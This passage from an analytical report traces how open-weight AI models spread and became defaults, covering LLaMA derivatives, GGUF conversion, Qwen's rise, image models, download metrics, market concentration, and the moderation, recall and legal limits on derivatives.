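Not all of this can be credited to LLaMA. Google's PaLM had combined SwiGLU and rotary positions a year earlier, and a laboratory reading the same papers could have arrived at the same design. The evidence of direct influence is better for Qwen and DeepSeek. Alibaba's researchers described the first Qwen as a modified LLaMA, and DeepSeek's said that their first language model largely followed LLaMA. DeepSeek also released that model in a form that loads through the LLaMA code in Transformers, Hugging Face's standard software library.

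Laboratories had good reasons to copy the design. It had worked in LLaMA at several sizes, existing programs could run the new weights, and testing an alternative at full scale costs as much as training another model. This looks like what Liebowitz and Margolis called first-degree path dependence, since nobody has shown that another combination would have been much better. The table also shows that developers could depart from LLaMA when they saw a real advantage. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the attention mechanism almost entirely because storing long conversations had come to require a lot of memory.

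Hugging Face's model trees rightly leave out models that share only LLaMA's design, because Meta's license conditions, LLaMA's biases, and adapters made for LLaMA do not carry over to them.

### The case of Yi-34B

In November 2023, many people wrongly assumed that Yi-34B used LLaMA's weights because it shared LLaMA's architecture. The Chinese startup 01.AI had just released the model, which quickly rose to the top of Hugging Face's ranking of open models. Eric Hartford, a developer known for fine-tuning models, then wrote on Yi's Hugging Face page that it had exactly LLaMA's architecture, except that two sets of weights were renamed from `input_layernorm` to `ln1` and from `post_attention_layernorm` to `ln2`.

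Both names refer to the learned weights in RMSNorm. Each of Yi's 60 layers has two lists of 7,168 of these weights, for a total of about 860,000 of the model's 34 billion parameters. But programs find weights by name, so one written for LLaMA would look for `input_layernorm`, fail to find it and stop. Hartford asked 01.AI to restore the usual names because so many tools depended on them, and another user soon published a copy with the names changed back.

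Critics accused 01.AI of hiding that Yi's design came from LLaMA. The company replied that it had trained Yi from scratch, and that its engineers had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back. It agreed to adopt the LLaMA names. The new names would have done little to hide the match, since anyone could see it by comparing the two models' layers, as Hartford did. But 01.AI could have avoided the suspicion by crediting LLaMA's design from the start.

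No evidence emerged that Yi contained any of Meta's weights. Its documentation later stated, rightly, that Yi used LLaMA's architecture but was not a derivative of LLaMA. Once Yi's tensor names matched LLaMA's, people could fine-tune, quantize and run it with programs written for LLaMA as soon as they downloaded it, though they still could not use LLaMA's adapters. 01.AI therefore benefited from others' work on LLaMA's tools without taking on the restrictions in Meta's license.

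### From llama.cpp to GGUF

The most important of those tools is llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov published it on 10 March 2023, a week after a link to LLaMA's weights appeared on 4chan. He had already written ggml, a small mathematical library, and used it to run Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. llama.cpp used the same library and four-bit quantization to run the smallest LLaMA on a laptop.

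The first quantized files stored weights in blocks of 32. Each weight took four bits, and each block needed a scale, a number that converts the rounded values back to roughly their original size. With a 32-bit scale, a block took 32 × 4 + 32 = 160 bits, or five bits per weight. In May 2023, the developers cut the scale to 16 bits, which lowered the average to 4.5 bits per weight. The file for the smallest LLaMA model shrank from about 4.2 gigabytes to 3.8, but files in the old format stopped working, and users had to download or convert them again.

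Each file in the early format, usually called GGML after the library, began with a fixed series of unlabeled numbers for settings such as the model's width and number of layers. The program identified each number only by its position. The series had no room for additional settings, and inserting one would have made every existing file unreadable. This limitation was tolerable while people used the format almost entirely for LLaMA and its fine-tunes.

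GGUF replaced llama.cpp's earlier file format in August 2023. In a GGUF file, every setting has a name, so a program can skip settings it does not recognize and developers can add new ones without breaking old files. One field gives the model's architecture, and others hold what the program needs to split text into tokens. Users had to convert their models again, but for most of them it was the last time. At about the same time, llama.cpp added support for Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi unrelated to Llama, and dozens of other designs followed. Mistral 7B files listed `llama` as their architecture because the same code could run them.

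People now use the GGUF format for models that have little in common with LLaMA. QuantStack, a volunteer account on Hugging Face, offers GGUF versions of an image editor, a video generator and a family of models that interpret pictures. Popular desktop programs such as LM Studio and Ollama are built on llama.cpp, and Hugging Face's model search lets users filter models by the programs they work with.

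Inspiring all this work gave LLaMA no lasting protection. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, people downloaded GGUF versions of Qwen models about 39.6 million times a month, nearly twice the figure for Google's Gemma and more than five times the figure for Llama. The program that made LLaMA usable at home was now also being used to run its competitors. This is an example of carry-over between defaults, which reduces a newcomer's disadvantage in Arthur's model.

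### The people who convert models

Volunteers and small companies, rather than the models' developers, make most GGUF versions of open models. Alibaba's Qwen team had published almost none of the GGUF versions of its models that Hugging Face counted in summer 2026, and few of the ten largest model families had many official ones.

Longpre and colleagues describe the accounts that convert and repackage models as a new layer between base-model developers and users. Three accounts that mainly do this received over 22% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, publishes files for LM Studio and received 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. The other two supply files for ComfyUI and for MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own computers. Among the most popular models, quantized versions' share of downloads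 rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

The AI Wire reports that the number of repositories labeled as GGUF rose by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, while the number labeled for Transformers rose by 16%. Better labeling of existing files may account for some of the increase. According to Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google is Unsloth, an account that republishes models in ready-to-tune form.

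According to data published by Longpre and colleagues, Unsloth created its GGUF repository for DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released the model. Bartowski, an independent converter, created one for a smaller version within the hour. A new developer can therefore count on outsiders to make its model usable on home computers almost at once, if the model attracts their attention and has a design the tools support.

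Users of converted models depend on the converter's judgment. A converter chooses how many bits to keep and whether to copy the license, and can introduce errors that users may blame on the original developer. Converters can also fix mistakes. In March 2024, Unsloth's founders, working outside Google, reported eight bugs in the available implementations of Google's Gemma models, some of which made fine-tuned versions less accurate.

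By July 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face had GGUF versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has about 284 billion parameters, and Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion. At 4.5 bits per weight, the first would take up roughly 160 gigabytes and the second about 1.6 terabytes. Some enthusiasts connect several machines to run models of this kind, but Kimi K3 is still impractical for most people to run at home, even in GGUF format.

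Conversion is also less automatic than these numbers suggest. GGUF can store the weights of a new design, but llama.cpp cannot run them until someone writes code for its calculations. When Alibaba released Qwen3-Next in September 2025, with a faster substitute for attention in most of its layers, llama.cpp users waited until late November for full support. An ordinary Qwen3 model with new weights would have worked immediately. Tools built around the common design therefore make it harder to introduce a new design than a new model of the same design, at least for developers who leave the work to volunteers. OpenAI avoided such a delay with its gpt-oss models in August 2025 by arranging support before the release.

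Chip companies have recently begun converting models too, though not necessarily to make them portable. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other organization, and 华尔街见闻 reports that many of these were versions optimized for their own chips. AMD uploaded converted copies of many very large models without releasing an original base model of that size. A builder who relies on such a copy can still switch models fairly easily, but may have to find or make a different conversion before switching to another company's hardware.

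## How long a default lasts and what replaces it

The default open language model has changed at least three times since early 2023. Builders moved from Meta's LLaMA to models from Mistral, a French startup, then back to Meta for Llama 3, and then to Alibaba's Qwen. The default image model changed more slowly. In both fields, people and programs still download models that few builders choose for new work, so whether a default has ended depends on whether one measures downloads or new work.

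### From Llama to Qwen

The best record of these changes is a monthly series by Lambert and Brand, which gives each developer's share of new fine-tunes and adapters. It starts in November 2023, too late to show how large a lead the first LLaMA had.

Meta's share of new derivatives that November was 25%. In December, Mistral's was 57%, although the company had released its first model, Mistral 7B, only in September. LLaMA had come out seven months earlier, and developers had already built Alpaca, Vicuna and llama.cpp around it. This head start did little to slow Mistral's adoption, partly because Mistral 7B could run in tools built for LLaMA.

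Meta won builders back with Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Its share peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

When Qwen took the lead is less clear. Lambert and Brand put it as early as June 2024, but they also attribute most of that month's spike to spam. Meta's peak came two months later, so June is probably too early. Qwen's lasting rise seems to have begun with Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024. From May 2025, Qwen had about 40% or more of new derivatives. Neither Mistral's lead nor Meta's second one seems to have lasted a full year, while Qwen's has lasted at least a year and a half.

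The 69% covers only derivatives whose named parent is on Lambert and Brand's list of leading language models. According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day. Only 180 to 210 of each day's new repositories, about 8%, were Qwen derivatives. Many of the others are not language models or name no parent.

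Qwen has roughly kept up that pace. It had passed 170,000 derivatives by Hugging Face's report of 30 November, or at least 150 new ones a day since the August report. 凤凰网 also reports that Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, collected likes faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face, with more than 13,000 in its first month. Alibaba has now begun to publish Qwen4. Qwen's Hugging Face page lists a Qwen4 collection and a newly uploaded 35-billion-parameter model, but it is too early to tell whether builders will adopt them.

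Qwen has remained the default family, but the weights builders start from keep changing. An adapter for Qwen2.5-7B does not fit Qwen3-8B because the two models' layers have different widths. A builder who moves up a generation within Qwen has to retrain the adapter, as does one who switches to Google's Gemma. Staying with Qwen mainly saves the builder from learning a new developer's habits and checking a new license.

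People who use a hosted model can switch much faster than people who adapt a model, since they may only have to change the model's name in their program. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of the text that open models processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The figures cover only each month's ten most used open models, so some use of Llama may have continued. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, when a model that Xiaomi had released in December had 27.2%.

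### Why builders switched

The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face attributes Qwen's rise to its steady releases, range of sizes and Apache 2.0 license. Lambert and Brand had earlier credited Llama 3's success to its license and range of sizes. Better performance and Meta's turn to closed models may also have contributed to Qwen's rise.

The highest-scoring model does not necessarily become the default base, though performance clearly matters. In December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 overtook the best American open model in Arena, a ranking based on people's blind comparisons of two answers. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for most builders to fine-tune. DeepSeek then led on OpenRouter, where users don't have to run the model themselves, but it did not become a popular base. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports about 6,000 derivatives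 for DeepSeek by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 for Llama and more than 113,000 for Qwen. Builders seem to want the best model they can afford to train, though the derivative figures are not broken down by size.

Most developers who build on open models can afford only a small one. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters receive about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and Qwen has 44% of the downloads in that range. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the smallest version had 109 billion parameters. Qwen3 came out the same month in sizes from 0.6 billion parameters up. But a lack of small models cannot explain why Meta's share started to fall, because Llama 3.1 and 3.2 had come in sizes from one billion to 405 billion parameters.

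Licenses do not explain the whole sequence either. Mistral 7B had an Apache license, and many builders left it for Llama 3, whose license has more conditions. Qwen2.5 suggests that license terms have some effect. Alibaba released the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions under Apache but restricted the 3-billion-parameter version to noncommercial use. By May 2026, the instruction-trained versions of the two Apache models had 175 million and 133.8 million downloads, and that of the restricted model had 89.4 million, still more than twice as many as Meta's Llama 3.2 model of about the same size. This is only weak evidence about builders, because the figures count downloads rather than derivatives and the three Qwen models suit different uses.

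Chinese developers now have a general advantage in licensing. 华尔街见闻 reports that 81% of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 had an Apache or MIT license. Of American models that size, 29% had one of those licenses, 41% had custom terms, and 30% had no stated license.

Google and Mistral also released models frequently during 2024 and 2025, but Lambert and Brand describe adoption of those models as stagnant compared with Qwen's. Interest in Qwen lasts beyond its launches. Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, found a fairly steady flow of new Qwen derivatives throughout the first seven months of 2026 and called the family "part of the default workflow" for developers.

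Meta's turn to closed models came too late to have caused most of Llama's decline. By May 2025, a month after Llama 4 came out, Llama's share of new derivatives had settled at about a tenth. Meta's later absence from open releases may help explain why that share did not recover. Meta did not return to open weights until 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters and an Apache license.

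The available data cannot show how much each of these causes contributed, because Qwen had several advantages at once. It offered good small models, mostly under permissive terms, and replaced them often. Once it led, it also had the largest stock of derivatives, which could attract more builders for the reasons Arthur described. Rai describes this cycle for Qwen and adds that Alibaba strengthened it by offering the models to companies through its own cloud service. Monthly shares would look much the same whether builders were following one another or separately judging Qwen best. To tell which, researchers would need to know which models builders tried before choosing, and whether those who had never seen the popularity figures chose differently.

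Qwen's popularity did not keep OpenAI, a late entrant with a famous name, out of the market for open models. OpenAI had released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025, so it had almost no recent derivatives to attract users when gpt-oss came out. By May 2026, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss had 68.3 million downloads, the most of any tracked model between 10 and 50 billion parameters and nearly twice as many as the leading Qwen model in that range.

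Downloads of Meta's Muse Glimmer suggest that having once supplied the default model gives a developer little advantage. Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million downloads by the end of November 2026, about 16 weeks after its release, according to 凤凰网. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model of similar size released a day later, had 2.44 million. In February, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had reached 2.1 million in two weeks. The Qwen figure combines several official versions and the other two may not, but Meta would still be far from its old position even after a generous correction for this.

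### American models on Chinese bases

A model's nationality has done little to stop developers from switching to it. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organizations published in the first seven months of 2026 were built on Chinese ones. The count includes fine-tunes, quantized copies, format conversions and versions adapted to particular chips, so it is better evidence of which models Americans wanted to run than of how much new work they did.

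They also had few domestic bases to choose from at that size. In each of those seven months, the largest new Chinese open model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of them, no new original American model reached 130 billion. The main American models above 100 billion were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and two from startups, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. A company that wanted a very large open model could choose a Chinese base because there was no comparable American one, even if it wasn't locked in.

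If American labs release more original models, the share of derivative models built on Chinese ones could fall quickly. Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-2-Mini received 6,921 likes within 13 days in the fall of 2026, a record for a Western model. But likes show curiosity rather than use. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) notes that only one of the 25 most liked models is also among the 25 most downloaded.

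### From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Flux

Image models have no monthly record like Lambert and Brand's, so the order in which defaults changed has to be inferred from smaller studies and download rankings. Longpre and colleagues found that image generators of the same type as Stable Diffusion had about a fifth of downloads in both 2023 and 2025, so interest in them stayed about level while builders switched from one to another.

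SDXL, released in July 2023, was the first successor that many people built on. It received 1.4% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted between 2020 and 2025, more than any other image generator in their top ten. The ranking may understate version 1.5's popularity, because Runway deleted the model's original repository. On Civitai, version 1.5 was still the base for most of the top adapters in January 2025, so SDXL seems to have been used alongside it instead of replacing it.

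In June 2024, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which often drew badly distorted bodies. Civitai temporarily banned models based on it because the license was unclear. In August, Black Forest Labs released Flux. The company's founders included Esser and Rombach, who had led the work on the original Stable Diffusion. By the time Laufer and colleagues collected their data in 2025, one version of Flux, FLUX.1-dev, had more direct derivatives recorded on Hugging Face than any other model.

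In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues collected, Flux had about 40% as many derivatives as Stable Diffusion, even though Flux had been out for only a few months and Stable Diffusion for more than two years. Their search favored Flux, but builders still clearly adopted it quickly.

Many hobbyists moved from SDXL to FLUX.1-dev, evidently because its better pictures outweighed two drawbacks. FLUX.1-dev is harder to run because it has 12 billion parameters, more than four times as many as SDXL's image network, and its license forbids commercial use of the model without a separate agreement. Like the move from Mistral to Llama 3, this is evidence against a permissive license being the main reason one default replaces another.

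Software switched models more slowly than adapter makers did. In the year to August 2025, the two re-uploaded copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had almost three times as many downloads as the package of text encoders that many Flux users needed.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 lasted roughly two years as the main base model for images, longer than any language model family before Qwen. The large collection of adapters that users could not retrain themselves probably helped. But it also had fewer serious rivals. Version 2 disappointed people and SDXL needed a better graphics card, while a strong new language model came out every few months.

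More candidates for the default image model have appeared since, including Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, all released in the second half of 2025. Nobody seems to have published comparable derivative or download figures for these or for the image models released in 2026, so it is unclear which model is now the default.

### Old models in the download counts

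Older models persist far longer in the download rankings than in the derivative figures. In Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, 13 of the 25 most downloaded repositories dated from 2022 and none from 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. Some of the 13 are probably older, since the site's creation dates go back only to March 2022.

One old model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. It turns text into a list of 384 numbers so that a program can search documents by meaning. People seldom talk about it, and it has only 5,156 likes. It had about 300,000 downloads per like over those seven months, compared with 60 for Kimi K3.

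Embedding models can be hard to replace. Suppose a company has used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to convert ten million documents into numbers for search. Another model would produce numbers with different meanings, so the company could not use it to search the documents already converted and would have to convert them all again. This is a better example of switching costs than most chat models, but we can learn little from it about which language model people choose to build on.

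The main objection to these rankings is that nobody deliberately chose most of the downloads. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including requests from scripts. The figures for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 work out to more than seven million downloads a day. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, whose automatic tests downloaded OPT-125M, a small Meta model from 2022 that hardly anyone used. A team that runs such tests on fresh machines 50 times a day adds 18,250 downloads a year to a model it may never use for anything else.

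Longpre and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. They counted at most one download per user per day, which would reduce that team's total to 365. For most of their rankings, they also counted only downloads within a year of the model's creation, reasoning that a better or more efficient model is usually available by then. The one-year limit excludes downloads by tests that keep fetching OPT-125M.

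The one-year filter is sensible for measuring what is newly popular, but it cannot be used to test persistence, because it removes the downloads of a company that has run the same model for three years along with those made by scripts. It also counts a fresh copy of an old model as new, which is why Stable Diffusion 1.5 appears in the 2025 ranking. And it misses automated downloads of recent models. OpenAI's largest early CLIP model has 2.1% of all downloads even after filtering, and many of those must have come from Stable Diffusion's original software, which downloaded it automatically as a text encoder.

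Older language models also remain prominent in Lambert and Brand's totals. In May 2026, the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion parameters was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from July 2024, with 152.4 million downloads. A Mistral 7B model from 2023 was fifth and Llama 2 was ninth. Lifetime totals favor older models, but age does not fully explain the rankings. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged about 6.7 million downloads a month over its first 20 months, while its successor, Qwen3-8B, averaged about 4.8 million over 13. Among the smallest models, the newer generation did better, so builders and their software do not always favor the older one.

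Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) applied the one-year filter to 2025 downloads and still found more than 500 million for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, compared with more than 750 million for Qwen2.5. (These totals are higher than Lambert and Brand's, probably because they include copies that other accounts uploaded.) Llama was therefore not far behind in downloads in a year when most new derivatives were already built on other models.

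A developer's share can also fall while use of its models stays fairly steady. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), which AI models wrote using Hugging Face's statistics, credits each download to the developer of the original base model. Downloads credited to Meta fell 19%, from 50.7 million in September 2025 to 40.8 million a year later. Total downloads of all language models rose 2.8-fold in the same period, so Meta's share fell from about 16% to 4.6%. An automated analysis is weaker evidence than Lambert and Brand's paper, but it is plausible that most existing users kept what they had while the growth went to other models.

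New derivatives are better evidence of persistence than downloads, because somebody has to make each one. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of them from May 2025 to March 2026, although Meta released few models in that time. Similarly, Llama's total on Hugging Face rose from 27,000 derivatives in the earlier count to about 32,000 in August 2026, a gain roughly a seventh the size of Qwen's.

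The counts do not separate established builders from newcomers. Newcomers may be following an old tutorial or may find a 2024 model good enough. Only newcomers who pass over a better model would show that Llama's old ecosystem still attracts people.

### Whether the market is becoming more concentrated

A succession of defaults is compatible with a market that depends heavily on one supplier at a time. To measure this dependence, Longpre and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge competition. It is the sum of the squares of every developer's market share:

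*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

Four developers with 25% each give an index of 0.25, while one with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52. Because the index squares each share, it depends mostly on the largest ones. Longpre and colleagues therefore also calculated the Gini coefficient, which compares the whole distribution with a perfectly equal one.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, mostly for models that classify or compare text and images. Concentration fell after Stable Diffusion came out, as thousands of volunteers began to publish their own models. Developers outside the top 20 went from about 20% of downloads to more than half. In 2025, concentration began to rise again, mainly because of DeepSeek and Qwen. Longpre and colleagues suggest a cycle in which a new technology spreads development across more producers, and the most successful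 ones then consolidate it.

A country's share of downloads depends on whether copies of a model are credited to the uploader or the original developer. Longpre and colleagues credited uploaders and found that, among models created in the year to August 2025, China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%. More than half went to unaffiliated users and international online groups. In 2025 figures reproduced by The Decoder, which credit the country of origin, China had 44.2% and the United States 27.9%. The periods differ slightly, but much of the gap probably comes from volunteers' copies of Chinese and American models. Many people may be publishing models that come mostly from a few developers.

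The shares Lambert and Brand report for new derivatives give a rough estimate of the concentration index, which is the sum of squared shares. In February 2026, Qwen's 69% and Meta's 11% alone put the index at about 0.49. In August 2024, when Meta led with 44%, the index cannot have been higher than about 0.40, even if a single rival had nearly matched Meta. A license condition or hidden flaw in the leading family therefore reaches a larger share of new language models under Qwen than at Meta's peak.

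## What can still be changed after a model has spread

Nobody can alter the weights on other people's computers. Developers, hosting sites and governments can still make a model harder to find or riskier to use, but each can affect only some of the models in its lineage.

### Recall

A company that runs its own closed model can switch it off for everyone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a case from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open-weight models have no such "kill switch". Their developers can only delete the original files or ask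 others to delete copies, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak.

When Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion on the model's page, Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that Stability AI considered the release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face put a warning on the page and asked both companies to explain themselves, in public if possible. Runway's chief executive replied that Patrick Esser of Runway had co-developed the model, that it had an open license, and that there had been "no breach of IP". The chief executive also thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion.

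The license on the earlier public versions is irrevocable, so once a model is properly released under it, the owner cannot simply cancel the permission users already have. The license also lets anyone distribute derivatives. One commenter argued that Stability AI therefore had no case over version 1.5, because it was a further-trained copy of those earlier versions. That goes too far, since two companies can still agree to keep a derivative private.

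Runway removed version 1.5 in August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still available. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report on abuse images in the LAION dataset, wanted distributors to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such images. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Stability AI had once claimed version 1.5 as its property but by then was stressing that it had not released the model.

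The removal did little to reduce the model's use. Longpre and colleagues ranked models created over the following year by downloads, and two re-uploaded copies came second and fifth. Hawkins and colleagues reported more than three million downloads a month for version 1.5 in early 2025, when Hugging Face had only copies of it. But programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working. One user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, could not download it for a training project, and someone replied with the address of an identical copy.

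Even a complete recall of version 1.5 would have left its full fine-tunes and merges working, because they contain all the weights they need. Adapters are more vulnerable to a recall because they need a matching base, but one surviving copy of the base is enough for all of them.

### Hosting sites and payment companies

Hosting sites can remove derivatives that the original developer has never heard of, if they can identify them. In 2023, Civitai relied heavily on uploaders to label their own models. According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), the site seemed to review a model by hand only if the uploader had tagged it as depicting a real person or a minor. It prohibited nonconsensual pornography but hosted both celebrity models and pornographic ones, which users could easily combine. Users could also offer a bounty for a model of a particular person.

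Civitai changed its rules under pressure from the companies that processed its payments. It first banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped people from earning money on likenesses of real people (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). It still lost its card processor, and card payments were to stop on 23 May 2025 (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). Civitai then banned all models of real people, which 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes to the payment companies and to new laws. The payment companies had this influence because Civitai sold memberships and credits for generating images. They would have had much less influence over volunteers sharing files for free.

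According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. They gave the files names such as "LORA" or "Test model" so that nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity. A separate website let people look up a deleted model by its old name, its old address or its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents.

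Hugging Face could use the same hashes to find exact copies, but not altered ones, because changing even one weight changes the hash.

Sources also disagree on whether these models broke Hugging Face's rules, which prohibit sexual content "created without explicit consent". 404 Media found nothing in the rules that expressly banned models of real people. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) treat models made for sexual deepfakes of celebrities as clear violations, and cite reporting that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. A rule about images is hard to apply to a model that can make both permitted and prohibited images. Civitai's broader ban avoids this problem, but it also led to the removal of two models of Vladimir Putin that people might have used for satire.

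In *Monet*, the widest count of where such models go, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models advertised for uses that the major sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting each version and copy separately. About three-quarters were for sexual content, and 935 were for imitating real people. CivArchive, a site that preserves models from other sites, listed 8,318 of the total, of which Civitai had already removed 997, or 12%. This percentage does not show what share of banned models survived, because nobody counted all the ones that disappeared.

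Nearly half of the models dated April 2025 in this collection reached CivArchive the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers were moving to a more tolerant site. It seems more likely that archivists copied the models in bulk, since CivArchive lists only models from elsewhere and new uploads to Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May.

Hugging Face stored many of the archived files, and Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to a fairly small group of 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had no description or an empty one, which makes them hard for moderators to notice but also gives Hugging Face a pattern to search for. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes communities that left model-hosting sites altogether and switched to ordinary file-sharing services when Civitai began removing models of real people.

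Companies that run models for customers can intervene more effectively than those that only host files. Of the models they identified, Wang and colleagues found 3,930 on two such services, nearly all on Runware. A service like this can screen every image it generates, whichever derivative produced it, and its customers cannot turn the screening off.

### Legal duties of people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose AI model several duties, including publishing a summary of the training data and adopting a policy on copyright. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³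 arithmetic operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models in the Act's highest risk category.

Very few derivatives come close to the threshold, which would be 50,000 processor-hours for the first version of Stable Diffusion. Hawkins and colleagues report that someone with 20 pictures of a person can make a deepfake adapter in about 15 minutes on a home computer. Quantizing or merging models also takes little computation.

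Cursor's Composer 2 may be an exception. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for a quarter of the total computing and Cursor's own training for the rest. If so, the modification used three times as much computing as the original, or nine times the threshold. Even then, Cursor's duties as a provider would cover only its own changes, so it would have to describe the data it added but not the data Moonshot had used.

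The threshold spares hobbyists paperwork they could not manage, and it leaves most models in a lineage with no provider except the original developer. Ten successive fine-tunes that each took 5% of the computing needed to train the original model would together take half that amount, but none would cross the threshold if regulators measured each one separately. Other rules in the Act still apply to companies that sell finished AI products, whichever model the products use.

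The original developer may also have fewer duties, because the Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they are in the highest risk category. Under the guidelines, a license that forbids commercial use or limits the number of users does not qualify for the exemption, which would exclude Llama's license because of its 700-million-user clause.

### Laws on intimate deepfakes

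American federal law on nonconsensual intimate images mainly targets the images themselves. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, websites that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This procedure covers only images, so a victim cannot use it to have an adapter that generates them removed.

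Arkansas went further with a 2025 law that lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer "did not have reasonable safeguards in place", as Kamachee and colleagues explain. This could make the developer of a base model responsible for what other people do with it. It is unclear what would count as a reasonable safeguard in a model that users can retrain, or whether a court would still treat a heavily modified derivative as the original developer's technology.

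Britain also targeted the images first. The Online Safety Act made it a crime to share an intimate deepfake without consent but, as Hawkins and colleagues noted, not to make one. In 2025 Parliament made it an offense to create such an image of an adult, or to ask someone else to. The government has also targeted the tools. It drafted the Crime and Policing Bill partly to criminalize making, possessing or distributing AI models optimized for child abuse imagery, and in December 2025 it announced a ban on creating or supplying "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

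A law against tools built for abuse can reach the adapters and apps at the end of a lineage. It would not normally cover the general-purpose model they started from, because nobody optimized that model for abuse. Prosecutors also need a defendant they can identify, so websites are easier targets than anonymous uploaders. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued to close a group of sites that made fake nudes of women and girls.

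### The 2026 debate over restricting open weights

In July 2024, the US government found no need to restrict open models for the time being (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*). The success of Chinese models reopened the question. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source* reports that senior officials spent weeks in 2026 discussing sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese developers, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them.

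Technology companies objected in a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that startups, universities and public institutions need models they can build on without training their own. By 24 July, 77 organizations had signed, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined later.

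Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of using safety to protect its sales of closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and a crackdown on developers who train models on the output of more advanced ones. Many of the signatories had commercial interests too. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services.

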